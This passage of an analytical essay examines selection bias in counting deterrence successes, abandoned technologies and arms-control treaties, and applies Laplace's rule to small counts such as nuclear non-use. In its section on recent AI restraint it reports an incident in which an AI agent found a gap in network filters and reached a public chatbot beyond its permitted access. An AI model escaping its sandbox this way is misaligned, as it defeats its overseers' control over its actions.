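Huth and Russett included a crisis in their list if the challenger made an observable threat and the defender made an observable counterthreat, through public statements or troop movements. They counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger used force and the fighting killed more than about 200 people, or if the defender made substantial concessions under threat of force. Otherwise, they counted it as a success.

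Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, object that this tells us too little about what governments intended. States move troops for many reasons, including bluffing, and a threat can't have prevented an attack that nobody intended. Lebow and Stein wanted evidence, often from documents, that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to resist. As Fearon (2002) recounts in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, most of the crises they rejected failed this test. For instance, they judged that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and they found no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning to attack Turkey in 1947.

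Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, reply that the documents aren't available for a number of crises. They also wanted rules for judging intent that a researcher could apply without considering how the crisis ended, and Lebow and Stein hadn't supplied any. This is a serious problem because a historian who knows that the challenger backed down may decide that it never seriously intended to attack. Successes would then drop off the list while failures stayed on it, which is another way of selecting cases by their outcome. Huth and Russett's rules have the opposite weakness, because they can count a bluff as a success for deterrence. They therefore probably count too many successes, while Lebow and Stein probably count too few.

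Researchers can also disagree about a crisis when the facts aren't in dispute:

- In 1970 Syrian forces intervened in Jordan, and Israel threatened to respond. Huth and Russett count this as a success because deaths stayed below their threshold. Lebow and Stein say that the United States and Israel forced Syria to stop an attack already under way, which isn't deterrence.
- In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin but didn't attack it. Huth and Russett count a success. An earlier study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke counts a failure.
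- In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, note that Russett treated this as a success and George and Smoke as a failure, while Lebow left it out because it wasn't acute enough.
- At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Huth and Russett count a failure. Lebow and Stein first counted a partial success and later a failure. Fearon thinks that British and French threats and concessions together held off an imminent attack, so neither label fits well.

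The Munich crisis suggests that two categories, success and failure, are too few. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduces a new set of crises from 1895 to 1985, adds compromise as a midpoint between them. Fearon would also ask what the challenger could have got without a fight. If a small country would have given up a province under pressure, and its protector's warning prevented that, the warning achieved something even if the challenger never planned to invade.

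The result can also depend on when the researcher stops watching. One of Lebow and Stein's two successes was Egypt's attempt in May 1967 to deter Israel from attacking Syria. Israel attacked in June, and Huth and Russett dismiss a success that lasted a week. (They reject the other one too. It involved an American warning to Turkey not to invade Cyprus in 1964, and they say that the United States threatened to suspend economic aid, not to use force.)

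Geddes gives an example of the same problem from economics. Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile ended in 1961, after two unusually good years, and suggested that rival groups might learn to stop pushing prices up. Inflation soon rose again. Collier and Mahoney defend Hirschman, who had also allowed for the opposite interpretation in a sentence that Geddes left out of her quotation. But a less careful reader could easily have taken the two good years as proof that Chile had solved its inflation problem.

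### Why the most credible threats often fail

Fearon argues that better coding wouldn't have settled the dispute. He thinks both sides overlooked how states get into crises.

Fearon's argument begins before any threat, when a leader who is thinking of challenging another state already has some idea of whether the defender would fight. Critics at home will attack a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, and Fearon calls this political damage audience costs. An opportunist, who wants an easy gain and would retreat if the defender resisted, will therefore tend to avoid defenders that look ready to fight. A leader who wants the prize badly enough to go to war over it may challenge them anyway.

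A defender that looks resolute will thus face few challenges, and most of them will come from determined opponents. The defender knows that such a challenger is probably serious, so it has little reason to bluff, and any counterthreat it issues is probably sincere. But the challenger expected resistance and went ahead anyway, so even a sincere counterthreat is unlikely to change its mind.

A defender that looks irresolute attracts opportunistic challengers. If the defender unexpectedly mobilises its forces, the challenger may suspect a bluff but still back down, because it never wanted to take much risk of a war. Fearon concludes that threats made during a crisis are "most likely to fail when they are relatively most credible".

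In his account, a more credible threat should still have a better chance of working in any given crisis. Credible threats look less effective when one compares different crises, because the most credible ones tend to face the most determined challengers.

Fearon illustrates this with two decisions by German leaders. In a dispute that ended in 1903, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts. American officials had said they wouldn't oppose this as long as nobody took territory. Then the United States concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany agreed to arbitration, even though it was doubtful that President Roosevelt would have gone to war.

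In July 1914, by contrast, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria against Serbia while apparently believing that Russia was about as likely to fight as to back off. When Russia began to mobilise, German leaders had little doubt that it would fight, and they went to war anyway. The less credible threat was the one that worked. This fits Fearon's theory, but two crises can differ in many other ways, and he says the 1914 evidence is supportive rather than decisive.

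He also tested the idea with Huth's data. If he is right, anything that shows in advance that a defender is likely to fight should be associated with its threats failing more often once a crisis has begun. This was true of alliances and geographical closeness. Arms supplies fitted the theory in reverse. Defenders that supplied arms to the threatened country were, surprisingly, less likely to fight for it, but their threats were more likely to succeed. Trade didn't fit, because defenders that traded heavily with the threatened country were more likely to fight and their threats were also more likely to succeed. Three of the four measures therefore support the theory.

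Signorino and Tarar (2006) later reanalysed data from two earlier studies with a statistical model based on the states' strategic choices. They found that many of the factors in deterrence don't consistently raise or consistently lower the probability of war, although earlier statistical methods had assumed they did. A rule such as "the stronger the defender's forces, the safer its ally" could therefore hold in some crises and fail in others.

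Fearon's theory could explain why the counts conflict. Lebow and Stein included only crises in which both sides had serious intentions. This selected the crises with the most credible threats, where Fearon expects immediate deterrence to fail. Lebow and Stein took the low success rate as support for a psychological theory, in which leaders who feel compelled to challenge ignore warnings or react violently to them. But Fearon's theory also predicts a low rate, even if every leader calculates rationally. The low rate alone therefore does little to favour either theory, and deciding between them would take evidence about how leaders in these crises made their decisions.

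### The same disputes with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 200 states would each like to take something from a neighbour that has a protector. Of these, 100 expect the protector to fight, and the other 100 doubt that it will. In each group, 80 states are opportunists and 20 are determined.

Only 2 of the 80 opportunists and 10 of the 20 determined states challenge the resolute protectors. Sixty opportunists and all 20 determined states challenge the doubtful ones. The protector answers every challenge with a counterthreat. If the protector is resolute, all the opportunists who made a challenge back down, as do 20 percent of the determined challengers. If the protector is doubtful, 90 percent of the opportunist challengers and 10 percent of the determined ones back down.

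| | Resolute protectors | Doubtful protectors |
|---|---|---|
| States that would like to challenge | 100 | 100 |
| Challenges by opportunists | 2 | 60 |
| Challenges by determined states | 10 | 20 |
| Total crises | 12 | 80 |
| Crises where the challenger backs down | 4 | 56 |
| Crises where the challenger attacks | 8 | 24 |
| Success rate in crises | 33% | 70% |

The resolute protectors do better at every stage. They prevent 88 of 100 challenges, while the doubtful ones prevent 20. In a crisis, they are more likely to persuade either an opportunist or a determined state to back down. They suffer a third as many attacks. But their threats fail in two-thirds of recorded crises, because nearly all the opportunists were deterred before a crisis began.

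A researcher who counted all 92 crises would find 60 successes, a rate of 65 percent. One who counted only the crises with highly credible threats would find 4 successes in 12, a rate of 33 percent. The two could agree on the facts of every crisis and still report very different rates. An adviser who saw only the last row of the table might tell a protector to leave its enemies unsure whether it would fight. A resolute protector that took this advice would face more than six times as many challenges and three times as many attacks.

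The example makes deterrence look good because it assumes that all 200 states wanted to make a challenge. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 100 states facing resolute protectors wanted to, and that the same 12 went ahead. The protectors would have prevented 8 challenges instead of 88, but the record of crises would be identical. A list of crises therefore can't establish how much general deterrence achieved. That would require evidence about the states that did nothing, such as abandoned war plans or records of leaders deciding that a challenge was too dangerous.

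### The 1989 debate over case studies

Scholars had argued about the use of deterrence cases before these counts appeared in their final form. In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a symposium on rational deterrence theory. According to this theory, a state attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving things as they are, given the chance that the defender will retaliate. Several scholars had argued from detailed case studies that the theory was wrong, because leaders in real crises misjudged risks and misread their opponents in ways it didn't allow for.

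Achen and Snidal replied that these case studies mostly covered crises, in which deterrence had already broken down to some degree. When deterrence works well, there is often no crisis to study. Even if the theory were right about nearly every potential conflict, a book about crises would consist largely of failures. Achen and Snidal complained that George and Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) rarely describes anything else in hundreds of pages. They judged such tests of the theory "so biased as to be useless".

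They still thought case studies were better than any other method at finding the factors that matter and suggesting generalisations for a theory to explain. They objected when researchers then used the same cases to test the theory.

George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, answered that the abstract theory was of little use to policymakers. It couldn't predict the outcome of individual cases, and it barely covered challengers with several options or the use of inducements alongside threats. They also argued that deterrence can fail in different ways for different reasons, so a search for one universal cause is unlikely to succeed.

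George and Smoke's 1974 book described three patterns of deterrence failure. A challenger might present the defender with a fait accompli, test its reaction with a limited probe, or apply controlled pressure. George and Smoke wanted to know why challengers chose one over another, and they looked for the answer in how challengers saw the risks and the defender's commitment. Because they were comparing kinds of failure, cases of failure were the right ones to study.

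Collier and Mahoney seem right to conclude that the two sides were largely asking different questions. Achen and Snidal wanted to know whether a general theory was true, which requires looking at successes as well as failures. George and Smoke mostly wanted to explain how failures differ. But at a few points in their book they also say that their cases show the theory's assumptions are mistaken, and Achen and Snidal's criticism applies to those claims.

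The criticism has limits, because some versions of rational deterrence theory make claims about how leaders think, and a study of failures can test those. In *Rational Deterrence*, another contribution to the symposium, Jervis finds that many case-study results contradict the older deterrence theory but are consistent with other theories that assume rational leaders. Many more, he says, don't fit the assumption of rationality at all, because leaders often behave inconsistently. A few well-documented examples are enough to refute the claim that leaders always calculate rationally, but they don't show how often leaders fail to do so, since a leader who judged the risks correctly and decided against a challenge wouldn't appear in a book about crises.

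Achen and Snidal's argument doesn't give much positive support to deterrence theory either. If the case studies are a biased test, the failures of deterrence they describe count for less against the theory, but supporting it still requires evidence that deterrence has succeeded.

### Measuring general deterrence

Anyone who counts crises to show that deterrence works or fails should first say which kind of deterrence the claim is about. A figure such as 34 successes in 58 estimates how often threats work after a challenge, in crises like those on the list. It can't show whether general deterrence is strong or weak. Strategists who cite nuclear history often care most about general deterrence. MAIM, for example, is meant to discourage states from bidding for AI dominance in the first place.

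To measure general deterrence, researchers have to include times when no crisis occurred. One method is to compare all pairs of states, whether or not they ever had a crisis. This tends to understate the effect of deterrence, because many of the pairs have no quarrel and deterrence makes no difference to them. Achen and Snidal give an example. Suppose that an alliance with the same superpower appears to make war between two states 10 percent less likely, but half of the pairs never had hostile intentions. The whole effect must come from the other half, where the true figure is 20 percent. A researcher who knows the direction of this error can treat the result as a minimum.

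Another method is to follow pairs of rivals over many years and count the quiet years as well as the crises. Lebow and Stein suggested something like this, and Huth and Russett agreed and had already begun work on it. Rivals have something to fight about, so a quiet year between them is better evidence of deterrence than a quiet year between Portugal and Peru. But the researcher still has to decide which states are rivals. If the test is whether they have clashed repeatedly, the list will leave out any pair in which deterrence worked so well that they never clashed.

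## Counting technology bans when abandoned technologies are forgotten

Histories of technology leave out cases, much as lists of rival states do. A weapon that a committee rejects may leave behind only a memo, whereas one that a state builds leaves factories, veterans and museum pieces. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that lasted, or that someone recorded, as all the cases. In the history of technology, it encourages the belief that people eventually build everything they can.

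Edward Teller, a physicist who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, once planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it, and few people have heard of it. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, uses it as an example in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He argues that frightening new weapons and failures of arms control "loom particularly large in historical memory", while rejected projects are mostly forgotten. He concludes that people underestimate how common technological restraint is, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology despite a strong incentive to do so.

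The four failures that Barnett and colleagues cite, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, all involve technologies that everyone knows. A successfully suppressed technology would be much less likely to come to mind. Maas adds that people may also misread the abandoned projects they do remember. If a state gave up a weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked.

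Secret breaches cause the opposite error. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Anyone listing successful bans in 1978 would probably have included the Convention and counted the Soviet Union as compliant.

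Counts of technology bans miss abandoned projects that have been forgotten, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. They can also include bans that were broken in secret, which makes restraint look more common. We can't assume that the two errors cancel out. Battleships are hard to hide, so a list of naval treaties probably contains few undetected breaches, but a germ laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, so a list of biological weapons bans may contain more.

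### Two collections of abandoned technologies

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, set out to find the missing cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project includes a case only if someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The group looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related literature.

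Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases in detail, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* sets out the lessons:

- Geoengineering, in this case, means cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
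- Many countries have prevented or discouraged the construction of nuclear power stations. Italy banned them, and American safety rules made them about ten times as expensive to build.
- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had won approval by the usual route.

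The group concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially if regulators enforce them. It thinks regulators are cautious partly because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists also have a lot of influence while a field is small. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering for years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of geoengineering papers grew more than twentyfold. This is good evidence that the taboo had held research back, but it also shows how quickly one prominent person can end such restraint.

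AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists candidates the group hasn't investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

Maas has a much longer working list of about 160 candidates. His essay's examples include a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and nuclear-powered aircraft. He also includes long delays, such as the five thousand years that weavers worked without the flying shuttle, a simple device invented in 1733.

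Both collections select on the outcome, because the researchers looked for cases of restraint. Nobody made a matching list of tempting technologies that people went ahead with, so neither collection gives a rate of restraint.

### Which entries are really restraint

The longer list has a different weakness because many of its entries may not involve restraint at all. An entry should count only if someone had a real incentive to pursue the technology and concern about its effects, rather than high costs or poor performance, stopped them.

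Early electric cars fail the second test. Maas notes that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But buyers who wanted to tour had a practical reason to prefer petrol cars, which could travel much further because the batteries of the time stored very little energy for their weight. Culture may have affected the engineering too. If people had cared more about exhaust fumes, investors might have put more money into batteries, and electric cars might have kept up. Even so, buyers gave up electric cars because they liked petrol cars better, not because they feared what electric cars would do.

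Several other entries also fail. Weavers could not have resisted the flying shuttle before anyone had conceived of it. In the early 1990s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing, which seems to reflect disappointment more than caution. The United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, but communications satellites soon made the needles unnecessary anyway.

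Maas writes that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion only "in a few cases". His list is therefore best read as a set of leads for historians, and the number 160 shouldn't be used in any calculation.

AI Impacts' three cases are stronger, but the group says its biggest doubt is about who would have gained from the technologies. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them for it. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by selling them a month or two sooner. If nobody could capture the value, there was no strong temptation to go ahead. Most of the benefit of geoengineering is also decades away, so it isn't surprising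 that no government has tried it yet. The resistance to small experiments is harder to explain without concern about the consequences.

Nuclear power shows that cost and concern can be hard to separate. Public concern may have caused much of the expense that could explain why utilities stopped building reactors. AI Impacts points out that reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them, as most technologies do. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly, and also led engineers to build fewer plants and so learn less from them. If this account is right, nuclear power should count as a partial case of restraint. Anyone applying the second test has to ask why a technology was expensive, because a successful campaign against it can make it look like a commercial failure.

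### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Paul Scharre, who doubted that military AI competition counts as an arms race, has also collected attempts to control weapons, including ones that failed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 of them, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. Their verdicts fall into five groups:

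| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, with no qualification | 14 |
| Successful with exceptions, or partly successful | 15 |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 29 (71 percent) were at least partly successful. The share rises to 85 percent if we also count the agreements that worked for a while, and falls to 34 percent if we count only the first row.

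How many bans count as successes depends on the claim being tested. The treaty limiting missile defences lasted from 1972 to 2002, and the one banning intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1987 to 2019. Both failed if the goal is to rid the world of a weapon permanently, but if the goal is to delay a dangerous form of AI by a few decades, treaties that last this long would be remarkable successes.

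All three figures are much more encouraging than the four failures in Barnett and colleagues' essay, but they measure something narrower than how often states hold back. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception and that states usually compete without it. Their list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrict and most negotiations that produced no agreement, such as those over the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The 44 entries also aren't independent tests, because some of them overlap. Four concern chemical weapons, for example.

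Some ratings are also open to dispute. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one of those exceptions was a superpower. They give the same rating to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, which hinted in 2014 that it might leave the ban, has since left.

Most of the successful bans cover weapons that aren't very useful, which is the most serious problem for anyone drawing lessons about AI. No army needed to put weapons on the moon. Germany gave up its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing any prisoner who carried one. The ban on blinding lasers still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they lose little by obeying it. These cases are consistent with Barnett and colleagues'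 narrower claim, which covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages.

Chemical weapons are a better test. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which makes soldiers slower and less accurate, yet most states have refrained from using it. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation does more than law to keep states to such limits. In the Second World War, Germany used gas extensively but never against an enemy that could retaliate with it. AI Impacts' rule would exclude this kind of restraint because the harm avoided would have fallen on the state itself. A strategist thinking about rival AI powers should probably include it, since mutual fear is one of the few things that might restrain both.

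### Correcting for missing cases

Simple arithmetic shows how much forgotten cases could matter. Suppose that researchers hear about only some of the occasions on which people held back from a technology, and only some of those on which people went ahead. The number of known restraints is the true number multiplied by the share that someone recorded, and the same goes for pursuits. Dividing one by the other gives

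observed odds = true odds × (recording rate of restraint ÷ recording rate of pursuit).

In an invented example, historians know of 10 cases of restraint and 30 of pursuit, so restraint seems to happen 25 percent of the time. But if they record only 20 percent of restraints and 90 percent of pursuits, the 10 known restraints imply about 50 in all, and the 30 known pursuits imply about 33. The true rate of restraint would then be 50 out of 83, or about 60 percent.

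That calculation assumes every known restraint is genuine. If half of them are like the electric car, only 5 are genuine, which implies 25 in all and a rate of 25 out of 58, or about 43 percent. Survivorship bias lowers the estimated rate and careless labelling raises it, so a researcher who corrected only one of them could end up further from the truth.

A secret breach distorts the count more than a spurious entry does. Correcting a spurious entry, such as the electric car, only removes it from the list, but correcting a secret breach moves a state from the restraints to the pursuits, which changes both totals.

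The 20 percent is the weak point, because nobody knows the real figure. The next table varies it while keeping the 10 restraints, the 30 pursuits and the assumption that historians record 90 percent of pursuits.

| Share of restraints recorded | Restraint rate if all 10 are genuine | Restraint rate if 5 are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 90% | 25% | 14% |

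The same evidence is consistent with anything from 14 to 86 percent, depending on the recording rate we assume. Maas is right that the visible record probably understates restraint, but we can't use the formula to calculate by how much without an estimate of that rate.

The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake might help estimate how many technologies have been abandoned, including forgotten ones. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two historians searched separate archives for abandoned weapons projects, and one found 10, the other found 8, and 4 appeared on both lists. The first historian found half of the second's cases, so she probably found about half of all such cases, which would put the total near 20. This only works if the searches are independent. Famous projects tend to turn up in every search,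 which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. For example, Maas and AI Impacts both mention Excalibur, an American plan for a space laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which is among the better-known cancelled weapons.

Historians can do better still by studying a class of decisions with nearly complete records. Nuclear weapons programmes come close, because governments and scholars have looked hard for them. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If each programme belonged to a different state, 71 to 76 percent of those states ended up without the bomb. Not all of them showed restraint, since some may have lacked the money or skill, and others had a powerful ally to protect them. But the list gives historians a fixed set of decisions to investigate one at a time.

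Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of control, while Scharre and Lamberth call the treaty against their spread a "tremendous success" by the standards of the time, when many experts expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades. Both can be right, because Barnett and colleagues are judging whether anyone built the weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth are judging how many did. Which standard suits AI depends on the danger. Stopping most developers helps a great deal if harm grows with their number, but a success rate of 75 percent would not be enough if a single system could cause a global catastrophe.

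### Recent restraint in AI

Because the historical record is so patchy, recent cases from AI itself are an appealing alternative. They involve the right technology and some of the right companies, and people recorded events as they happened.

OpenAI has halted work on its strongest models more than once. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. On 20 September, an AI agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools, according to Prokerala's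 *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Training had resumed by 24 October, when The Jakarta Post published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI had an incentive to continue. It wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and rivals were still working. It gave safety as its reason for pausing, and nothing suggests that the models were performing badly. It may also have had a smaller commercial motive. Nine days before the September incident, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause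 in training could free some of that capacity for paying customers, so it may have been a smaller sacrifice than at another time.

The pause passes both tests well enough to refute the claim that a leading AI company can never stop while its competitors carry on. It shows that OpenAI took safety seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would accept a long or permanent halt, because it lasted less than five weeks and OpenAI tied its end to a specific repair and further tests. The Chinese news site 千龙网 (Qianlong), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), notes that ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers kept running throughout, so OpenAI didn't have to give up its income. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed under tighter controls.

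Bayes' rule shows how much a short pause like this should change an estimate of whether a long halt is feasible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pause had a 90 percent chance of happening if companies and governments could sustain a long halt, and a 70 percent chance if they couldn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so someone who thought a long halt had a 20 percent chance of being feasible should raise that to about 24 percent.

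The pause shows even less about a worldwide halt, because one company made the decision alone. During the August pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic did respond to security incidents of its own by moving about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training, according to Qianlong. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. The precautions that the two companies took after their own accidents are not a binding agreement between them, let alone one that also covers developers in China.

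Recent cases are also recorded unevenly, but the bias probably runs in the opposite direction from the historical one. A company that pauses for safety has good reason to announce it, and reporters cover the announcement, while companies don't announce that training is continuing as normal. In a count of news stories about AI companies, restraint could easily be recorded at a higher rate than pursuit, and correcting for this would lower the estimate of how common restraint is.

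The European Union has used law to restrain AI by banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Lawmakers added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban had taken effect in December. Lawmakers can therefore outlaw a particular use of AI within months once they agree that it is harmful.

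But European governments gave up very little. The apps offer no military advantage and little economic advantage, and companies can still build and sell more capable image generators for other purposes. The ban on blinding lasers is similarly narrow and easy to accept. The European ban applies in only one part of the world, and by early December it had been in force for only a few days, too short to know whether the makers of such apps would obey it or move beyond its reach. The same amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Anyone who counts the ban as a case of governments restraining AI should also record the postponement.

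## Calculating what a small count supports

Allison's team counted twelve wars in sixteen rivalries. Even if no rivalry is missing and every outcome is coded correctly, the 75 percent figure is uncertain, because if two or three crises had gone differently it would have been about 60 or 90 percent. Bayes' rule can measure this uncertainty. In the earlier examples it was used to compare two hypotheses, but it can also compare every possible rate of war at once.

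### From a count to a range of rates

Call the true rate of war p. If the cases are independent, the probability of s wars and n − s peaceful outcomes, in a given order, is

pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The probability of getting 12 wars in 16 cases is about eight times as high if the underlying rate of war is 0.75 as if it is 0.5, so the count is good evidence against a rate of 0.5. But the probability is only 2.2 times as high at 0.75 as at 0.6, so the count barely helps distinguish those two rates.

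The next step is to choose a prior. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Multiplying the expression above by a constant doesn't change its shape, so the posterior has the same shape. Statisticians call this kind of curve a beta distribution. They write it as Beta(a, b), with a height proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Matching the exponents gives

posterior = Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s).

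The probability that the next case ends in war is the average value of p under this curve. The area under pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, where s! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. Weighting the curve by p adds one to both s and n, which makes the area (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing the second area by the first leaves

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the real ones, one of each outcome. Pierre-Simon Laplace supposed that history went back five thousand years and, as Norton recounts, used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, notes that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed it. The sunrise example is easy to ridicule because the rule leaves out everything people know about why the sun rises. The rule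 is more defensible when people know little beyond the count.

For the sixteen rivalries, the posterior is Beta(13, 5). Its average is 13/18, or 72 percent, and 95 percent of it lies between about 50 and 90 percent. Almost 98 percent of it lies above one half. If we accept the list and treat its cases as independent, the count supports the claim that such rivalries usually ended in war, but not a figure as exact as three in four.

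Neither of the two rivalries after 1945 ended in war, which gives a Beta(1, 3) distribution for the probability of war. Its mean is 25 percent, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 71 percent.

### When nothing has happened

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The observed rate over those 81 years is zero, but planners should not treat the risk as zero. If each year counts as a case, Laplace's rule gives a 1/83 chance, or about 1.2 percent, of nuclear use in war in the next year.

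Another standard starting point is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It adds half a case of each outcome instead of a whole one. The choice of prior hardly matters for the sixteen rivalries, where the estimate moves only from 72 to 74 percent. But for nuclear use, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6 percent a year, half of Laplace's figure.

The general formula shows why. Starting from Beta(a, b), the estimate after s events in n cases is

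(a + s)/(a + b + n).

With twelve wars, the numerator is 13 or 12.5, depending on the prior, and nearly all of it comes from real events. If there are no events, the numerator is a, which is 1 or 0.5 and comes entirely from the prior. More years without an event would lower both estimates, but one would remain about twice the other.

We can avoid choosing a prior by asking how high the annual risk could have been without making 81 quiet years surprising. At an annual risk of p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)⁸¹. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.6 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. The bound is the level of risk above which the record would be hard to explain, not an estimate of the risk itself.

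| Method | Risk of nuclear use in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 6% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 11% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 31% |

People rarely start from complete ignorance, so a prior based on actual beliefs is better than either default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one analyst in 1945 put the annual risk of nuclear war at 1 in 20 and another put it at 1 in 1,000, and that each gave this belief the weight of one imaginary event. After 81 years without one, the first should say 1 in 101 and the second 1 in 1,081. The first estimate has fallen by about four-fifths, while the second has barely changed. Eighty years without a nuclear war can refute the expectation of one within a generation, but they can't show whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. These estimates also don't correct for the fact that people could only count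 the years they survived.

Choosing a year as the unit can matter too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48 percent. They disagree because, before any observations, a uniform prior over the yearly rate implies a 91 percent chance of an earthquake in the first decade, while one over the decade's rate implies 50 percent.

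For an event that hasn't happened in T years, Sevilla and Erdil recommend putting the chance of another t years without it at 1/(1 + t/T), which doesn't depend on the unit of time. After 81 years without nuclear use, this gives an 11 percent chance of it in the next ten years. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives the same figure, because the choice of unit matters little over a record that long. They warn that their rule still includes an imaginary event. It will therefore overstate the risk when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

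### Has the long peace lasted long enough?

People who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace often point to the scarcity of large wars since 1945, which historians call the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether this period is unusual by comparing it with what an unchanging risk of war would produce.

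He used the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with 26,625 deaths or more. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but from 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years on average.

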